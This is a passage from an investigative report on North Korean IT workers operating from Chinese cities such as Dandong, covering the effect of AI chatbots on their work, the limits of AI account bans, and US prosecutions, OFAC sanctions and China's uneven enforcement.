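IT workers also earned good money before these tools spread. Christina Chapman had been running her laptop farm for two years when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. KMCTC's team nearly met its quota that year and earned less afterwards. Before that, according to the FBI's account in Zero Day, programmers for a China-based company called Yanbian Silverstar got remote jobs by using stolen identity documents and paying people in the United States to sit video interviews for them. A 2022 US advisory, cited in Flare's *Inside the North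 Korean Infiltrator Threat*, said one IT worker could earn more than $300,000 a year. The Journal's top figure in 2026 was about the same.

IC3's alert, published almost a year after Anthropic's report, says that North Korean IT workers "often possess high-level skills". North Korea also appears to be training them still, since Daily NK reported that the men who arrived in Dandong in August 2025 had first trained in Pyongyang. AI probably lets skilled workers take on more work and weaker ones get jobs they wouldn't otherwise get. Anthropic's claim may be true of some of the people it banned, but the evidence doesn't support it for IT workers in general.

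### Why revenue figures cannot settle the question

The UN estimated that the scheme had brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). MSMT's range for 2024 is $350 million to $800 million. The two ranges overlap so much that income could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as AI tools spread.

Even exact totals would not separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as the growth of remote hiring and the closing of North Korean payment accounts. AI may also reduce what IT workers earn, because a client who can build a simple website with a chatbot has less reason to pay a freelancer for it. To isolate the effect, researchers would need the hours and earnings of similar teams with and without AI, and nobody has published such a comparison.

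### The limits of banning accounts

If the IT workers could not code without Claude, some of them should have lost their jobs when Anthropic banned their accounts, at least until they found another chatbot. Anthropic doesn't report whether that happened. A banned user can also open a new account under another name, and these workers routinely invent identities.

Blocking whole countries has limits too. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in mainland China. But IT workers already mislead employers about which country they are in, and they can mislead AI companies as well. The propaganda accounts that OpenAI banned in June 2026 probably originated in China, so people there can evidently use ChatGPT.

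Workers can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that malicious users increasingly use several models, though its examples concern propaganda and phishing and don't show that IT workers do this. A team in Dandong could use a Chinese chatbot without hiding its location. It could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company could see its requests or ban the team.

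Bans are still useful to investigators. OpenAI points out that suspected IT workers exposed themselves by using ChatGPT at every step, which let the company trace their methods from the résumé to the remote laptop and warn other companies and the authorities. Workers who switch to models on their own computers will leave much less of this evidence.

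## What the United States and China have done

The United States prosecutes people who take part in the fraud and puts people and companies on sanctions lists. Prosecutors need a defendant in custody, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so they mostly catch facilitators on American soil. A sanctions listing, or designation, requires no arrest, so OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, can list a manager who never leaves Dandong. But a listing hurts him only if he needs dollars or if his partners fear American sanctions. China could send the teams home, but it has only partly done so.

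### American prosecutions

Few people charged while abroad end up in an American court. The table covers four cases, and its defendant counts date from the Justice Department's announcements.

| Case | People charged | Arrested or convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, January 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| Massachusetts, June 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| Georgia, June 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| Ohio, October 2026 | 14 | 2 |

Six of the seven people in the last column are Americans, and the Netherlands is holding the seventh for extradition. The Florida case includes two North Koreans, who were still fugitives when the Justice Department announced the sentencing of American facilitators. Employers in that case paid the IT workers more than $943,069 and spent over $1 million checking and repairing their systems. The Georgia defendants are four North Koreans who worked as a team in the United Arab Emirates and allegedly stole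 more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers.

The United States can prosecute facilitators who live abroad if their country cooperates. The Justice Department says Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who took part in a scheme that stole hundreds of people's identities, and that Poland extradited him in December 2024. In November 2025 the department announced guilty pleas by four Americans and a Ukrainian identity broker.

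In the Massachusetts case, Kejia Wang, a facilitator from New Jersey, travelled to Shenyang and Dandong, including in 2023, to meet overseas partners and IT workers about the scheme, according to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment. From about 2021 to October 2024, the group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. Wang and another New Jersey man hosted laptops and set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts, so that the IT workers seemed to belong to real American businesses.

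Wang's trips are the closest documented link between Dandong and salaried jobs at American companies. KMCTC's known jobs were mostly freelance, and Kyonghung IT mainly built gambling sites. But it is unclear from the summary whom Wang met in which city, and those people may have traveled from elsewhere. The foreigners charged are six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals, so the case doesn't identify any North Korean living in Dandong.

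The scheme brought in more than $5 million. Six American facilitators received at least $696,000 of it, or roughly 14 percent, whereas Christina Chapman charged about one percent of what her scheme earned. Employers lost at least $3 million. In early 2024, someone overseas also used a company laptop to copy technical data under US export controls from one employer, a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

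Investigators seized 29 bank and payment accounts, but these held only tens of thousands of dollars, less than two percent of the scheme's revenue. Much of the rest had already gone abroad. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that Wang agreed to plead guilty and that by October 2026 courts had sentenced several Americans, including New Jersey men who ran laptop farms, to years in prison.

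In the most recent case, on 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, the arrest of two of them, both Americans, and the seizure of about 187 devices. The group allegedly earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. According to a copy of the full announcement on the web forum Free Republic, ten other defendants are in China and the names of the remaining two are under seal. The announcement doesn't name the defendants' cities, so the case can't be tied to Dandong.

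The devices came from searches of more than 40 homes in Texas that September. The department did not answer when Greig asked whether the searches were related to the two arrests, so the 14 defendants and the 187 devices may belong to separate investigations.

The FBI had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms across 16 states by mid-June 2025. It then found more than 40 suspected sites in Texas alone, which suggests that North Korean teams can replace the facilitators they lose. According to an FBI warning quoted by Greig, the teams do this by looking for Americans in financial trouble and paying them to appear on camera, take drug tests or give fingerprints. They also hand whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary.

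These methods make the fraud more expensive, because more people want a share of each salary, and they give prosecutors more people to arrest. After an arrest in Texas, a team in a Liaoning dormitory loses its laptops and some of its jobs and needs a new facilitator, but its members remain there.

### American sanctions

OFAC has sanctioned two of the delegations in Liaoning. In August 2025 it sanctioned Shenyang Geumpungri, the Chinyong team in Shenyang, as a Chinese front company. The Hacker News' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions DPRK IT-Worker Scheme* reports that the team had made over $1 million in profit for Chinyong and another North Korean company since 2021. Chinyong had been under sanctions since May 2023, but its Shenyang team evidently kept operating.

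OFAC then sanctioned KMCTC on 4 November 2025, two weeks after MSMT's report on IT workers. It acted under Executive Order 13810, which allows sanctions on companies that operate in certain North Korean industries, including information technology. OFAC therefore didn't have to prove that KMCTC had defrauded anyone or had a team in Dandong. It also designated KMCTC's president, U Yong Su, for acting on the company's behalf.

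The listing blocks any property of KMCTC or its president that is in the United States or held by US persons, who must report it to OFAC. It also blocks any company in which listed persons together own at least half. US persons may not do business with any of them without a licence, nor may anyone else if the payment passes through the United States.

Foreign banks also risk secondary sanctions. A foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account, to handle dollars. OFAC can close or restrict that account if the bank knowingly carries out a significant transaction for certain listed persons, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. OFAC has marked KMCTC and its president as carrying this risk for banks.

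In practice, KMCTC can avoid much of this. It did not find work under its own name before the listing, and an American client who hires an Argentine freelancer cannot recognise the company from its entry on the list. Its pay went through Chinese citizens' accounts, and a bank that does not know such a customer is fronting for KMCTC is not knowingly serving it. The listing is a greater threat to partners who do know, such as a landlord or a money changer with dollar business of his own. Treasury did not report freezing any KMCTC money.

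The threat to banks would be more credible if OFAC acted on it. North Korean bankers and IT workers use many Chinese banks, but none of the sanctions rounds in August 2025, November 2025 and March 2026 included one. OFAC may be holding back because cutting a large Chinese bank off from dollars would affect far more than North Korea. Smaller banks may still become more careful about whom they serve.

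The list entries contain more information about Dandong than the press release does. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; North Korea Designations and Designation Update; Belarus Designations Removals* (2025) gives KMCTC an address in North Korea but places its president in Dandong. This supports the view that someone runs the company's Chinese business from the city, although the entry doesn't include a street address or the date he was last there. His listed passport expired in May 2026.

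Two of the other seven people listed that day also have Dandong addresses, so the city accounts for three of the eight, more than any other. Both are representatives of North Korean banks:

- Ho Yong Chol helped transfer more than $2.5 million for Korea Daesong Bank and managed transactions worth over $85 million for another group affiliated with the North Korean government.
- Han Hong Gil, an employee of Koryo Commercial Bank, coordinated more than $630,000 in transactions for another North Korean bank.

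Treasury doesn't connect either man's transactions to IT workers, so the $85 million should not be counted as their pay. But the entries are good evidence that North Korean bankers operate in Dandong, and IT workers there could presumably use those bankers.

OFAC directed its later rounds of sanctions elsewhere. In March 2026 it listed six people and two companies, including the North Korean IT company Amnokgang and facilitators in Vietnam, Laos and Spain. One of them, the head of a Vietnamese company, had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans. *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals for role in IT* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that OFAC added eight North Koreans and two Russians on 28 October 2026.

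### What China knew and did

Resolution 2397, which China voted for in 2017, requires China to send North Korean workers home, regardless of American sanctions or MSMT. China regards sanctions without Security Council approval as illegitimate, which gives it a reason to ignore OFAC's list but not to let IT workers stay, since the Council adopted the resolution. In March 2024, China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's expert panel.

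In 2024, an MSMT member told China about four delegations: KMCTC, Shenyang Geumpungri, the State Informatization Bureau and the animation studio in Dalian. According to MSMT, China has not indicated that it acted on the information. The United States later sanctioned KMCTC and Shenyang Geumpungri.

MSMT members have also given China information about traders who turn North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency into cash, including photographs, passport details and bank account numbers. These traders include the one who paid stolen money into the Dandong account in 2017. MSMT reports no sign of action against them either.

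China may have acted without telling MSMT's members. The groups it sent home in 2024 included IT workers, though MSMT doesn't say which teams they came from. Even if some were KMCTC's programmers, the company probably kept others in China, since Treasury described its teams there in the present tense in November 2025.

The reported expulsions from Dandong itself concern factory workers. Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations*, which relies mainly on Daily NK's unnamed sources, describes three cases:

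- In September 2024 China expelled all the North Koreans at one factory after police caught one of them walking around Dandong without permission.
- In early February 2025 three North Koreans from a factory in the Dandong Development Zone rushed to a hospital in an emergency without notifying the police first. China expelled more than 100 workers, although the factory's Chinese owner appealed.
- In mid-February 2025 another worker went around the city without permission, and China sent home everyone left at that factory, fewer than 100 people.

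Chinese police also became stricter with IT workers that year. In April 2025 they reportedly arrested one on suspicion of stealing Chinese military secrets, according to MSMT's 2026 report as described by Greig. MSMT adds that closer surveillance made it harder for North Korea to send new teams, and IT workers were having trouble entering China as of July. One North Korean company instead leased a building in Sinuiju, where its workers could use Chinese internet without crossing the border.

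This makes Daily NK's report of IT workers arriving in Dandong that August harder to believe. China may have relaxed its controls within weeks, or the men may have entered China posing as other kinds of workers. MSMT reports that one IT company sought Chinese residency permits for its programmers by presenting them as employees of a trading company, and that others tried to pass theirs off as garment workers.

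### Explanations for China's conduct

Such disguises suggest that Chinese officials may not always know who the programmers are. Local police could easily have mistaken the Kyonghung IT team, housed in a factory dormitory, for garment workers. But ignorance is a poor excuse for leaving the team there, because Resolution 2397 requires China to send North Korean garment workers home too. Ignorance also cannot explain why China did not respond on KMCTC, which a foreign government had identified to it by name.

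China tolerates North Korean labour in general. Workers must notify the police before leaving their factory or dormitory, so the police must know they are there. MSMT calls the recent return of workers from China temporary, and thousands of new ones arrived in 2025. China would not have let them in if it meant to carry out the resolution.

The best explanation for the arrest, the expulsions and the trouble at the border is that China tolerates North Korean workers only as long as they stay under its control and don't threaten its security. The two Dandong expulsions of February 2025 followed breaches of local rules on movement, although the workers' presence in China already violated the UN resolution. The arrested IT worker was accused of stealing China's secrets, not of defrauding foreign employers.

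Dandong's customs officers also seem to choose what to enforce. In early 2025 they reportedly required at least two extra inspections of goods bound for North Korea, mainly to stop luxury goods and other items under international sanctions. In 2026 they caught a truck carrying 15 types of smuggled goods and seized various machines but let household goods pass, according to *Chinese authorities seize smuggled goods bound for North Korea* (Hou, 2026). These cases involve goods rather than programmers, but they show that officials in the city can enforce restrictions on North Korea when they want to.

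This explanation is an inference about motives, based largely on unnamed contacts and on governments that are often at odds with China. It also fits the large repatriations of 2024 less well than it fits the expulsions. MSMT says that China wanted to reduce the number of North Korean workers, but does not say why. If the reason was a quarrel with North Korea, IT workers' prospects in Dandong may depend more on relations between the two governments than on what the workers do.

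### Responses in other countries

According to Greig, MSMT found that by July 2026 Argentina, Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam had taken meaningful steps in response to its report on IT workers. Argentina opened an investigation into a woman accused of laundering IT workers' earnings and froze some assets. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity documents, and its federal investigators are investigating two other people.

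Both countries acted against local facilitators. That is easier than expelling more than a thousand programmers sent by a neighbouring government, as MSMT wants China to do. But China could also prosecute its own citizens who lend IT workers their bank accounts or cash out the workers' cryptocurrency, and MSMT's members have supplied names.

There is less evidence on Vietnam. Greig describes American sanctions on Vietnamese companies and individuals, but no measures by the Vietnamese government.

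Laos is the closest comparison, because it has also hosted delegations. Its government set up a national committee to investigate the IT worker scheme and carry out the UN's rules. It confirmed that 19 of the North Koreans named by MSMT had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and said that all had left by 2025. It also said that several companies on MSMT's list did not exist.

Surveillance in Laos had already pushed IT workers out of Vientiane, at first only to the town of Vang Vieng. Others left Laos and continued working elsewhere. MSMT describes one delegation that moved to Vladivostok and began working there in late 2023, and lists members of another delegation who moved to China.
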